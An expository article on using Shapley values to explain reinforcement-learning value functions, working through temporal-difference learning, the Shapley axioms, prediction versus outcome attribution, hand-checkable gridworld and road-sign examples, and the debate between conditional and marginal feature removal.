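# Shapley-value explanations of value functions in reinforcement learning

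## Value functions, state features and Shapley values

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. Many agents rely on a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from the agent's current situation. The estimate is a single number, so people who have to check or trust the agent will often want to know what in the situation makes it high or low. One way to answer this comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players might share what they earn together. This approach treats each fact the agent observes as a player and the estimate as the players' joint earnings, then divides the estimate among the facts using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith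 and Şimşek, 2025) develops the mathematics of this approach.

### States, returns and the critic

At each step $t$ the agent observes a state $S_t$, takes an action $A_t$, receives a reward $R_{t+1}$ (a number, possibly zero or negative) and arrives in a new state $S_{t+1}$. A state with $n$ features is a list $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$, where each feature is a number or symbol the agent observes, such as a coordinate or "has key". The agent's policy $\pi$ gives a probability to every available action in each state. An episode is a run from a starting state to an end.

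The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow a state:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller $\gamma$ makes distant rewards count for less. The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy, $v^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$. Because the value depends on the policy as well as the state, the same board position can be worth much more to a good player than to a bad one. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), which covers learned value models for robots, likewise notes that a change of policy makes a return-based value inaccurate even when the task stays the same.

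The agent has to estimate $v^\pi$ from experience. The learned estimator, usually a neural network, is called the critic, and $\hat v^\pi$ denotes its output. In actor-critic algorithms, a separate component, the actor, represents the policy and is trained using the critic's estimates.

### How many rewards become one number

The simplest way to estimate a value would be to wait until the episode ends, add up the rewards and nudge the estimate towards the total. Temporal-difference learning, which *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) traces to Richard Sutton's work of 1988, avoids the wait. It relies on a consistency condition. Since $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$, the value of a state must equal, on average, the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. So after every step the algorithm moves the old estimate part of the way towards that sum:

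$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\,]$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate $V(S_t)$ moves toward the target. The target contains another estimate, $V(S_{t+1})$, and learning from one's own estimates in this way is called bootstrapping.

A small invented example shows the effect. An agent walks from a start to a key, carries the key to a chest and opens the chest for a reward of 10. All other rewards are zero. Here $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 0.5$, and all estimates start at zero.

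| After episode | At the start, no key | Key in hand | Key in hand, at the chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| very many | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

The chest's reward reaches the value estimate of the chest state in the first episode, the key state in the second and the start state in the third. By the end, holding the key has a value of 9, although no key has ever given a reward. In a richer environment, each state's estimate would combine rewards from many places and distances in this way, keeping only their sum.

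Summing expected rewards into a single value hides their size and timing. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a drone that can fly down a path with four coins worth 1 point each, or up a path with one treasure chest worth 4 points at the end. With a discount factor of 0.95, flying down has a value of 3.52 and flying up a value of 3.26. These similar values don't show that one comes from four small rewards on consecutive steps and the other from a single late reward. Towers and colleagues point out that the list of expected rewards can't be recovered from the value, even though the value is computed from that list.

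### Why the origin of a value matters

Reward provenance refers to the reward events that a value estimate represents or was learned from. The events it represents match those it was learned from as long as the environment stays the same and the critic is accurate. For example, the critic's estimate of 9 points for holding the key was learned from past openings of the chest and predicts the reward from the next one.

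Suppose that someone empties the chest after training, and that the agent can't see inside it. If the agent is still learning, its first walk to the empty chest lowers only the chest state's estimate, from 10 to 5. The key state keeps its estimate of 9 until the next walk, because the algorithm updated it before the agent found the chest empty. If learning has stopped, as it usually has by the time an agent is put to use, the critic keeps assigning 9 to the key state. That estimate reflects rewards from earlier chests, but no longer corresponds to any future reward. Neuroscientists call a stored number like this a cached value. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* explains that algorithms that learn without a model of the environment need little computation, but do worse than those that have a model when a rapid change makes past learning obsolete.

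In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each opening used up a key. When they tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the detours delayed the reward. In the terms of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a version of the same environment, keys have instrumental value (they lead to reward) but no intrinsic value (they aren't the reward), and the agent behaved as if they had both.

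That experiment recorded the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't show what its critic had learned about keys. Langosco and colleagues examined a critic directly in another game, CoinRun, where the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. They then compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic's estimate was therefore tied to the place where coins had been in training, even though all the reward came from coins. An engineer who saw only a high value near the end wall would have had no reason to suspect this.

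Feature attribution divides a state's value among features present at one moment, such as a coin or a wall, whereas the rewards behind that value are spread out over time. A large share for "has key" would be expected if keys give points, but also if keys open chests that give points. Linking the attribution to those rewards therefore needs a separate argument.

### The Shapley value

Cooperative game theory starts from a set $N$ of $n$ players and a characteristic function $w$, which gives for every subset (or coalition) $C$ of the players the payoff $w(C)$ that this coalition would obtain on its own. The payoff with no players at all, $w(\emptyset)$, is the baseline. It is often zero but needn't be. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

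$$\phi_i(w) = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[\,w(C \cup \{i\}) - w(C)\,\big]$$

The square bracket is the player's marginal contribution, the amount by which the payoff changes when $i$ joins a coalition $C$. If the players join one at a time, the fraction in front is the share of the $n!$ possible orders in which exactly the members of $C$ join before $i$. A player's Shapley value is therefore the average change in payoff when that player joins, taken over all orders. Shapley (1967) describes it in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

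Beechey and colleagues illustrate the formula with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B hold 49 seats each and party C holds 2, every member votes with the party, and a motion needs a simple majority. The payoff is 1 if the motion passes and 0 if it fails. No party can pass a motion alone, but any two can, since C's 2 seats bring either large party to 51. The motion therefore always starts to pass when the second party joins. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets $\tfrac{2}{6} = \tfrac{1}{3}$, and C has as much voting power with 2 seats as A or B has with 49.

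The Shapley values depend heavily on the characteristic function. If the parties held the same seats but the parliament required 60 votes, A and B would need each other, C could never change the outcome of a vote, and their shares would be one half, one half and zero.

Why average over orders, rather than share by seats or in some other way? The usual defence is a set of four axioms, conditions that a fair division ought to meet:

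- *Efficiency.* The shares add up to the whole difference between the full payoff and the baseline, $\sum_i \phi_i(w) = w(N) - w(\emptyset)$.
- *Linearity.* If a game is a weighted sum of two others, each player's share in it is the same weighted sum of that player's shares in the two, $\phi_i(\alpha u + \beta w) = \alpha\,\phi_i(u) + \beta\,\phi_i(w)$.
- *Symmetry.* Two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them get the same share.
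- *Nullity.* A player who never changes the payoff of any coalition gets zero.

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets all four. The core of the argument uses simple games, one for each group $T$ of players, that pay 1 once everyone in $T$ has joined and 0 until then. Players outside $T$ get nothing by nullity, those inside get equal shares by symmetry, and the shares add up to 1 by efficiency, so each member of $T$ gets $1/|T|$. Every game is its baseline plus a weighted sum of these simple games, so linearity determines its shares. In the parliament, the weights are 1 for each pair of parties and −2 for all three, so party A gets $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 - \tfrac23 = \tfrac13$, as before.

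That argument uses all four axioms. Beechey and colleagues mistakenly remark that nullity follows from the other three. A rule that split $w(N) - w(\emptyset)$ equally among all the players would satisfy efficiency, linearity and symmetry, but would still give credit to a player who contributed nothing. For explanations, nullity is arguably the most important axiom to keep, since without it an irrelevant feature could receive credit.

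To explain an agent with Shapley values, treat the values of the state features as the players and the number to be explained as the payoff. Shares can then be negative, because learning one more feature can lower an estimate as well as raise it. The characteristic function is difficult to define because it needs a payoff for every subset of features. It is easy to imagine a parliament with only two parties in the coalition, but a value function takes complete states as input and has no output for "has key, position unknown". Whoever applies the method must choose how to define the payoff when only some features are known, and more than one choice is defensible.

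### The road signs

Beechey and colleagues base their explanations on an example small enough to check by hand. A self-driving vehicle is travelling to a destination, and the two state features are the direction and distance shown on a road sign at each junction. The policy follows the signs, turning right at the first junction, where the sign shows (Right, 10 miles), and left at the second, where it shows (Left, 2 miles). The reward is −1 for every move and +10 for reaching the goal, with no discounting.

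| State | Policy's move | Rewards from here on | Return | Share of the vehicle's time | If it turns the other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Right, 10 miles) | right | −1, then −1 + 10 | 8 | one half | another route, equally long: 8 |
| (Left, 2 miles) | left | −1 + 10 | 9 | one half | off the map, episode over: −1 |

The fifth column shows the steady-state distribution, which is how often the agent is in each state when it follows its policy. The agent passes through both junctions once per episode, so each has probability 1/2. States along the alternative route don't appear because this vehicle never takes it.

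Turning the wrong way does no harm at the first junction but ruins the episode at the second, so information about which way to turn matters much more at the second. The features also duplicate each other. On the vehicle's usual path, a right arrow always comes with 10 miles and a left arrow with 2, so either one alone is enough to tell the junctions apart.

With the example in place, "what does the distance contribute to the value at this junction?" turns out to be two questions. One is about the forecast. A passenger who reads "2 miles" can tell that the trip is nearly over and expect a higher return, without touching the wheel. How much a feature adds to the predicted value in this sense is what prediction attribution measures, and the payoff to divide is the critic's estimate. The other question is about the driving. If the vehicle couldn't see some part of the sign, it might turn the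 wrong way and collect less. How much a feature adds to the return that the agent obtains is what outcome attribution measures, and the payoff there is the return of an agent that has to act with part of the state hidden from its policy. (Behaviour attribution, a relative of both, divides the probability of an action.)

People who apply Shapley values to a critic can easily mistake an explanation of its predictions for an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek warned against this in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023). Shapley values of a value function explain it as a predictor, on the assumption that the agent sees every feature when it acts, and they don't explain the agent's performance. The CoinRun agent shows how widely a critic and a policy can differ. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate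 peaked just to the left of the wall, but the agent walked through the wall all 114 times it got there.

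## Attributing a predicted value to state features

When all of a state's features are known, the predicted value is the critic's estimate for that state. Attributing this prediction to the features also requires a predicted value for when only some of them, or none, are known. Beechey and colleagues average the critic's estimates over all states that share the known feature values, giving more weight to states the agent is in more often.

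### The prediction game

Let $C$ be the set of known features and $s_C$ their values in the state $s$. The payoff of this coalition is

$$\hat v^\pi_s(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat v^\pi(S) \mid S_C = s_C\big] = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\hat v^\pi(s')$$

The weights $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ come from the steady-state distribution. States that don't match the known feature values get zero weight, and the remaining weights are rescaled proportionally to sum to 1. If all the features are known, only $s$ matches (unless another state has the same feature values), and the payoff is the critic's estimate $\hat v^\pi(s)$. If none are known, every state matches, and the payoff is the baseline, the critic's average output over the agent's experience.

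Only the forecaster lacks information, since the agent still sees the full state when it acts. The forecaster could also be an outside observer who uses facts the agent ignores, such as the distance on a sign when the vehicle follows only the arrows.

### Why the average is the best estimate

Suppose that someone has to guess the critic's output from the known features alone, using any rule $g$. Write $m(S_C)$ for the average defined above. The expected squared error of the guess splits into two parts:

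$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat v^\pi(S) - g(S_C))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat v^\pi(S) - m(S_C))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(m(S_C) - g(S_C))^2\big]$$

The cross term from expanding the square is zero because, within a group of states that share the known values, $m - g$ is constant and the critic's outputs differ from their mean by zero on average. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the guess $g$, so changing $g$ affects only the second, which reaches its minimum of zero when $g = m$.

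With the two junctions and no known features, the expected squared error of a guess $g$ is $0.25 + (8.5 - g)^2$. This is lowest at 8.5, where the error is 0.25, while a guess of 8 has an error of 0.5. In contrast, any guess from 8 to 9 minimises the expected absolute error.

This result concerns the critic's output, not the return. If the critic is accurate, the same average is also the best forecast of the return, because the expected return over a group of states is the average of their values. If the critic is wrong, the attribution describes the wrong estimate just as closely. This is useful for finding the critic's errors, but you can't tell from the shares alone whether the critic is wrong.

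### The road signs, step by step

Suppose a critic has learned the correct values, 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second. The vehicle spends half its time at each, so the baseline is $\tfrac12 \cdot 8 + \tfrac12 \cdot 9 = 8.5$.

Suppose that at the first junction the passenger reads the direction first. Only one state on this vehicle's route has a right arrow, so the forecast falls by 0.5, from 8.5 to 8. Reading the distance afterwards changes nothing. If the passenger reads the distance first, "10 miles" also identifies the first junction, so the distance changes the forecast by −0.5 and the direction changes nothing. Each feature's share is the average over the two orders, −0.25. The same reasoning applies at the second junction, but the forecast rises instead.

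| State | Both known | Direction only | Distance only | Neither | Direction's share | Distance's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Right, 10 miles) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| (Left, 2 miles) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The distance gets a negative share far from the goal and a positive one near it, as it should. The direction gets the same shares, although an arrow has no obvious bearing on how much reward is left, because on the vehicle's route a right arrow always means that the goal is far away. If the dashboard also displayed the junction number, three features would carry the same information, and each would get a third of the 0.5 instead of half. A small share can therefore mean either that a feature gives the forecaster little information or that other features give the same information.

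### Credit only for differences

The shares add up to the difference between the value and the baseline, which can be small even when the value is large. Suppose reaching the goal gave a reward of 1,010 instead of 10. The values at the junctions would be 1,008 and 1,009, the baseline would be 1,008.5, and every share would still be 0.25 in size. Nearly all of the predicted return comes from the goal reward, but no feature gets credit for it, because the vehicle is predicted to receive that reward from both junctions. For the same reason, every share is zero when all states have the same value, as they do in noughts and crosses against an opponent who never loses.

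Useful information can also get a negative share, even when nothing has gone wrong. Beechey and colleagues trained an agent on a small version of Mastermind, in which it has three guesses at a two-letter code made of As and Bs and loses a point for every wrong guess. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place. This clue helps by ruling out BB, but it gets a large negative share of the predicted value because the other possible clue, no letters in the right place, would have left BB as the only possible code.

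In larger problems, the features that predict the return are often signs of progress. In Minesweeper on a 4×4 grid with two mines, which has about 175,000 states, the same researchers found that opened squares got positive shares and unopened squares got negative ones. States with many unopened squares tend to have lower values because they usually leave more doubt about where the mines are.

### A coordinate that makes no difference to the agent

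*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* gives a clear example, Gridworld-A, of how a prediction can depend on information that the agent doesn't need. The grid has two columns and three rows, and both squares in the top row are goals. States 1 and 2 are the bottom squares, and states 3 and 4 are the squares above them. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. Each move subtracts 1 point and reaching a goal adds 10, so the best action in all four states is to go north, which is worth 8 points in states 1 and 2 and 9 points in states 3 and 4.

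The state features are the coordinates $x$ and $y$. The agent spends a quarter of its time in each state, so the baseline is 8.5. In state 1, if the forecaster learns $y$ first, the matching states are 1 and 2, both worth 8, so the forecast falls by 0.5. If the forecaster already knows $x$, the matching states are 1 and 3, which average 8.5, and learning $y$ also lowers the forecast by 0.5, to 8. The share of $y$ is therefore −0.5 and the share of $x$ is zero.

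But the agent goes north from state 1 whichever coordinates it can see, so it always collects 8 points. The 2023 paper treats this as a failure of the method, on the grounds that people would expect a coordinate that changes neither the behaviour nor the return to contribute zero. That expectation is right for someone asking what the agent needs to know, but −0.5 is correct for someone asking what the critic's estimate depends on, because the row determines whether the value is 8 or 9.

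### Why the shares average to zero

It is tempting to summarise a feature's importance by averaging its shares over all the states that the agent visits. With prediction attributions this always gives zero. For any coalition $C$, averaging the payoff over the steady-state distribution gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p^\pi}\big[\hat v^\pi_s(C)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[\hat v^\pi(S) \mid S_C\big]\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat v^\pi(S)\big]$$

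Each feature's share averages to zero across states because an average of group averages, weighted by group size, is the overall average. Every coalition therefore has the same mean payoff, the baseline, so the mean change when a feature joins a coalition is zero. A feature's share is a weighted sum of these changes, so its mean is also zero. Beechey and colleagues attribute this result to the efficiency axiom, but efficiency only guarantees that the shares of all the features together average to zero. The result for each feature depends on the averaging step above, which their proof also uses.

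In the earlier example of the key and the chest, the agent is in each of the three states once per walk. Its critic has learned values of 8.1, 9 and 10 for these states, so the baseline is their average, 9.03. The two features are whether the agent has the key and whether it is at the chest.

| State | Value | Share of the key feature | Share of the chest feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, no key | 8.1 | −0.69 | −0.24 |
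| Key in hand | 9 | +0.46 | −0.49 |
| Key in hand, at the chest | 10 | +0.23 | +0.73 |
| Average | 9.03 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, for instance, learning about the key first raises the forecast from 9.03 to 9.5, the average of 9 and 10. Learning about it after "not at the chest" raises the forecast from 8.55 to 9. These two increases average 0.46.

Every feature in every environment contributes nothing on average, so reporting this about "has key" would not distinguish it from other features. An engineer can still get a summary by averaging over a subset of the states. The key feature's share averages +0.35 over the two states in which the agent holds the key and is −0.69 in the state without it. Averaging the absolute values of the shares also prevents positive and negative shares from cancelling out.

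Another option is to change the payoff. Beechey and colleagues describe a method from supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) that divides a model's overall prediction error among its features. Applied to a critic, it would measure how much of the variation in the critic's output each feature explains. In the key example, the variance is 0.60, of which 0.29 is attributed to the key feature and 0.32 to the chest feature. These values show which features matter to the critic overall, but not whether a feature raises or lowers the estimate.

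### The first studies of critics, and a change of view

Engineers applied Shapley values to critics before anyone had worked out what the results meant. Most of them used SHAP, a Python package that computes Shapley values for any machine learning model and fills in the unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used it on the value function of an agent that responds to power grid emergencies (*Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control*, 2022). Three of them had published a conference paper on the same idea in 2020.

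Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan (2021), in *Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, combined SHAP with a deep Q-learning agent that controls traffic lights, using a neural network to predict the return of each available action. They concluded that their approach explains the agent's policy and helps people understand how it behaves in different traffic conditions. They also reported improvements of 21.49% in travel time, 27.97% in waiting time and 20.87% in speed over fixed-time traffic lights. Those percentages measure how well the agent controls traffic, so they are not evidence about the explanations.

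Beechey and colleagues classify both pieces of work as explanations of a value function. If that is right, the conclusion about the policy doesn't follow directly. An agent of this kind picks the action with the highest predicted return. A feature that raises every action's predicted return by the same amount would get a large share of each prediction but have no effect on the choice.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek at first dismissed Shapley-value explanations of value functions. Their 2023 paper claimed that the Shapley values of a value function have "no relation to the performance or behaviour of an agent", and described earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning as incorrect or incomplete. In its examples, including Gridworld-A, the paper mostly treated it as a defect that these values explain only the critic's predictions.

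By 2025 the same three researchers treated predictions as one of three things worth explaining, alongside behaviour and outcomes. They adapted the four axioms and the argument about squared error to the prediction game. In this framework, the SHAP studies of critics are a special case of prediction attribution, with independent features, that people had misread as an account of behaviour. Both papers use the same payoff formula, but the researchers changed their view of which question it answers. The later view seems better. The 2023 mathematics was correct, but an engineer who suspects that a critic has learned the wrong thing needs an explanation of the critic.

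"No relation" was also too strong, as one of the later paper's examples suggests. An agent rolls two dice and may re-roll either, both or neither. After each action the episode ends with probability one half, and the agent gets 1 point if the dice then add up to 10 or more. The best policy keeps 5s and 6s and re-rolls lower numbers, except that it must also keep a 4 next to a 6, which already make 10, for the published values to come out right. With a 3 and a 6, the value is 0.67, close to the baseline of 0.66, but the shares are −0.22 for the 3 and +0.23 for the 6, and the agent re-rolls the 3. Beechey and colleagues found that in all 36 states, a die has a negative share exactly when the best policy re-rolls it.

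They suggest that an agent could use prediction attributions to decide what to change, but their Minesweeper results are a reason for caution. The unopened squares in those results have negative shares, and some of them hide mines, so an agent that tried to change whatever had a negative share would eventually open a mined square and lose.

### Why one action and not another

Some critics estimate the action value $q^\pi(s, a)$, the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards. The 2023 paper extends the prediction game to these estimates by averaging $q^\pi(s', a)$ over the matching states. To explain a preference for one action over another, one can apply the same average to the difference between their action values. Because Shapley values are linear, each feature's share of this difference is its share of the first action value minus its share of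 the second.

In Gridworld-A, going east wastes a move in every square, so going north is always 1 point better. Because this difference is constant, both coordinates get a Shapley value of zero, which matches the intuition behind the 2023 paper. Going south wastes one move in the bottom row and two in the middle row, where it also takes the agent further from the goal. Going north is therefore better than going south by 1 point in states 1 and 2 and by 2 points in states 3 and 4. The baseline is 1.5, so $y$ gets −0.5 in the bottom row and +0.5 in the middle row.

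Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, propose counterfactual Shapley values, arguing that earlier uses of Shapley values couldn't directly show why an agent prefers one action to another. The payoff is the difference between the value of the best action and that of an alternative, or the average of this difference over the alternatives. In simple environments they compare the values of the states that the two actions lead to, and in more complex ones they recommend using the action values.

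They handle missing features by training a new policy for every non-empty subset of features, which means 15 policies for a state with four features, whereas the prediction game averages an existing critic's outputs. The payoff of a subset then reflects what an agent that had never seen the other features would learn. They say the payoff with no features is typically set to 0.

In Shi and colleagues' first gridworld, the best move from every square outside the goal column is to the right, and the three leftmost squares all have a value of 9. Before taking differences, they divide this value between the row and the column as 3.2 and 5.8 in the top square, 4.3 and 4.8 in the middle one, and 5.5 and 3.5 in the bottom one. They remark that the row shouldn't matter this much when the best action is to move along it. This happens partly because the baseline is 0. Whichever feature is added first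 is credited with all the value that the squares have in common, so the row gets credit for value that the agent could expect from any row.

Taking differences removes most of this. In the top and middle squares, moving right has a value 2 points higher than an action that leaves the agent in place, and the column gets all of that difference. But for the bottom square, the paper reports −1.2 for the row and +3.2 for the column, and attributes the discrepancy to the different paths the agent would take. This looks more like an error in the table, because the calculation uses the shares for a square in the middle row. With the table's shares for the square the agent would actually reach, the row again gets 0 and the column 2.

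The results for Taxi, a standard test in which the agent picks up and delivers a passenger, are harder to correct. In one state the taxi has reached the destination with the passenger on board, and the best action is to drop the passenger off. The average shares are −1.3 and −0.4 for the taxi's two coordinates, −0.02 for the passenger's location and +0.2 for the destination. Shi and colleagues conclude that the destination is crucial, because it is the only feature with a positive share. But if the baseline is 0, the shares must add up to the best action's average lead over the others, which can't be negative. These shares add up to −1.52. Either the baseline wasn't 0 or the figures contain a mistake, and in both cases it is unclear what the +0.2 measures.

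## What it means to remove a feature from a value estimate

The shares in the road-sign and key examples all came from averaging the critic's estimates over the visited states that match a partly known state. Other methods can give very different shares. Getting the critic's output for "10 miles, direction unknown" requires either putting some value in the direction slot or training another network. Shapley's axioms don't determine which method to use, because they apply only once the payoffs are fixed.

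Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list several published methods that apply Shapley's formula to the same problem and get very different results. They argue that this makes the uniqueness theorem meaningless as an argument for any one of them. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 explanation methods, including some that don't use Shapley values, all simulate the removal of features and differ partly in how they do it.

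### Filling the empty slots

Conditional removal uses the rule from the prediction game, $\mathbb{E}[\hat v^\pi(S) \mid S_C = s_C]$. When the explained state is one the agent visits, this rule evaluates the critic only on visited states.

Marginal removal keeps the known values and draws the others from the agent's experience without regard to the known ones:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat v^\pi(s_C, S_{\bar C})\big]$$

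Here $\bar C$ stands for the features outside $C$. Their values all come from the same visited state, so they keep their relations to each other but lose their relation to the known features. A passenger who has read only the right arrow would assume 10 miles half the time and 2 miles the other half, although no sign on the route shows a right arrow with 2 miles. The SHAP package removes features this way.

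A simpler rule takes the missing values from a single reference state $z$:

$$\hat v^\pi(s_C, z_{\bar C})$$

According to *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022), people often set the reference to zero or to the mean of the data. In the road example, the mean distance is 6 miles, which no sign shows, and an arrow has no mean. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) objects that such a reference can be arbitrary and prefers the model's average output as the baseline. But a well-chosen reference makes the question more specific. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that an explanation for a rejected loan applicant could use a reference with the same age, so that only things the applicant can change get credit. If the second junction is the reference for the first, the Shapley values explain why the critic values the first less.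 Drawing the reference at random from the agent's experience and averaging the shares gives marginal removal again.

### Two critics that agree wherever the vehicle goes

Beechey and colleagues publish only the conditional shares for the road signs. The figures for the other rules are new calculations from the formulas above.

Two combinations never appear on the vehicle's route, (Right, 2 miles) and (Left, 10 miles). Call the critic's outputs for them $a$ and $b$. Training never corrected either output, so they could be anything. At the first junction, marginal removal gives a payoff of $(8+a)/2$ when only the direction is known, $(8+b)/2$ when only the distance is known, 8 with both and 8.5 with neither. Averaging over the two orders gives

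$$\phi_{\text{direction}} = \tfrac12\Big[\tfrac{8+a}{2} - 8.5\Big] + \tfrac12\Big[8 - \tfrac{8+b}{2}\Big] = -0.25 + 0.25\,(a-b)$$

and, in the same way, $\phi_{\text{distance}} = -0.25 - 0.25\,(a-b)$.

Two critics can both output 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second. The distance critic doesn't use the arrow, so $a = 9$ and $b = 8$. The direction critic doesn't use the miles, so $a = 8$ and $b = 9$.

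| Rule, at (Right, 10 miles) | Distance critic: direction's share | Distance critic: distance's share | Direction critic: direction's share | Direction critic: distance's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Marginal | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Reference (Left, 2 miles) | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Conditional removal produces the same explanation for each critic because $a$ and $b$ never enter the calculation. Marginal removal gives all the credit to the input that the critic uses. Using the reference state does too, but the shares then add up to −1 because the comparison is with the second junction's value of 9 instead of the average of 8.5.

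The marginal result looks better here only because both critics output sensible values for signs that were absent from training. Suppose a third critic also outputs 8 and 9 on the route, but outputs 15 for (Right, 2 miles) and 5 for (Left, 10 miles). The direction then gets +2.25 and the distance −2.75. These shares are about five times as large as the 0.5 being explained, and they come almost entirely from two outputs that no reward influenced.

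Marginal and conditional removal give the same shares when features are independent, as in Gridworld-A, where knowing the column gives no information about the row.

### Should an unused input get credit?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal removal is correct in principle. The original SHAP paper had proposed conditional removal and treated the marginal average as a convenient approximation to it. Janzing et al. wanted to stop others from trying to improve SHAP by approximating the conditional average more closely.

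Janzing and colleagues treat the model's inputs as causes of its output. To find out what one input does, you set it to a value and leave the other inputs as they would have been. Causal theorists write this as $do(X_1 = x_1)$, Judea Pearl's notation, to distinguish it from observing that $X_1$ equals $x_1$. If you observe a right arrow, you know that the distance is 10 miles, but typing a right arrow into the critic doesn't change the distance input. They therefore distinguish an object's true feature from the value fed into the algorithm, and show that setting the inputs leads to the marginal average.

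Their first example has the same structure as the direction critic. A function returns its first input and ignores its second, but in the data the two inputs are always equal, with both 0 half of the time and both 1 the other half. When both are 1, conditional removal gives the ignored input a share of ¼. This doesn't violate Shapley's nullity axiom, which covers players who never change a payoff, because learning the ignored input does change the conditional average. But people who quote the axiom usually want it to mean that an unused input gets nothing, which isn't true under conditional removal.

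Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing in a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on records from a 442-patient dataset. Seven of the model's ten features had no effect on its output, yet conditional removal gave them non-zero shares. They note that this could lead someone conducting a fairness audit to wrongly conclude that a model uses a forbidden feature.

The sign of a feature's conditional share can also mislead about how changing that feature would affect the output. Consider a model with the output $100x + y$ and three equally common inputs, $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Raising $y$ always raises the output. But when $x = 1$, the share of $y$ is about +16.1 if $y = 0$ and −7.9 if $y = 1$, because $y = 0$ occurs only with $x = 1$, which adds 100 to the output. Similarly, a negative conditional share for "has key" wouldn't mean that the critic's output would rise if the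 key were removed from the input.

Conditional payoffs are averages of the model's outputs, so a feature's shares in two models add up to its share in their sum, as long as the list of features and the distribution stay the same. They also object that conditional shares fail linearity, using the models $y^2$ and $x$ and a rare input where both features equal 5. They give $y$ a share of 22.5 in the first model, nothing in the second, and 13.25 in the sum of the two. But they count only one feature as a player in each separate model. With both features as players throughout, $y$ gets 11.25 and 2, which add up to 13.25.

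Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for conditional removal in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, because marginal removal bases its explanations on impossible inputs and neural networks are often unreliable on data unlike their training data. They tested this on several artificial data sets of 10,000 points each, where the right explanation is known. The 20 features of a normal point are all noisy readings of one hidden number, and 1% of the points are outliers whose first five features break the pattern. A detector found every outlier, and the researchers counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features got the five largest shares. With marginal removal, about a quarter of the explanations were wrong when there was very little noise, and two thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional removal made far fewer errors.

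This experiment is an unusually hard test for marginal removal. The detector is designed to flag broken patterns, and mixing features from different points breaks patterns, so the method itself created outliers. A critic isn't designed to react to odd combinations, but there is also no particular reason to expect it to behave well on them, as the third road-sign critic shows.

Frye and colleagues' other main result concerns models that differ only on impossible inputs. They trained a network to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data. Marginal removal gave sex a global share of zero in the second version, while conditional removal explained both versions similarly. Frye and colleagues argue that the zero hides a bias, since the network can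 infer sex from the other features. By Janzing and colleagues' reasoning, the zero would be correct, because changing the entry for sex no longer changes the output. I think both descriptions are true of that network, since its output can be biased by sex without depending on the entry for sex.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) similarly concludes, after working through two real applications, that neither rule is right in general and that the choice depends on whether the attributions should be faithful to the model or to the data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still presents the same two options and computes a fairness test on US census data both ways.

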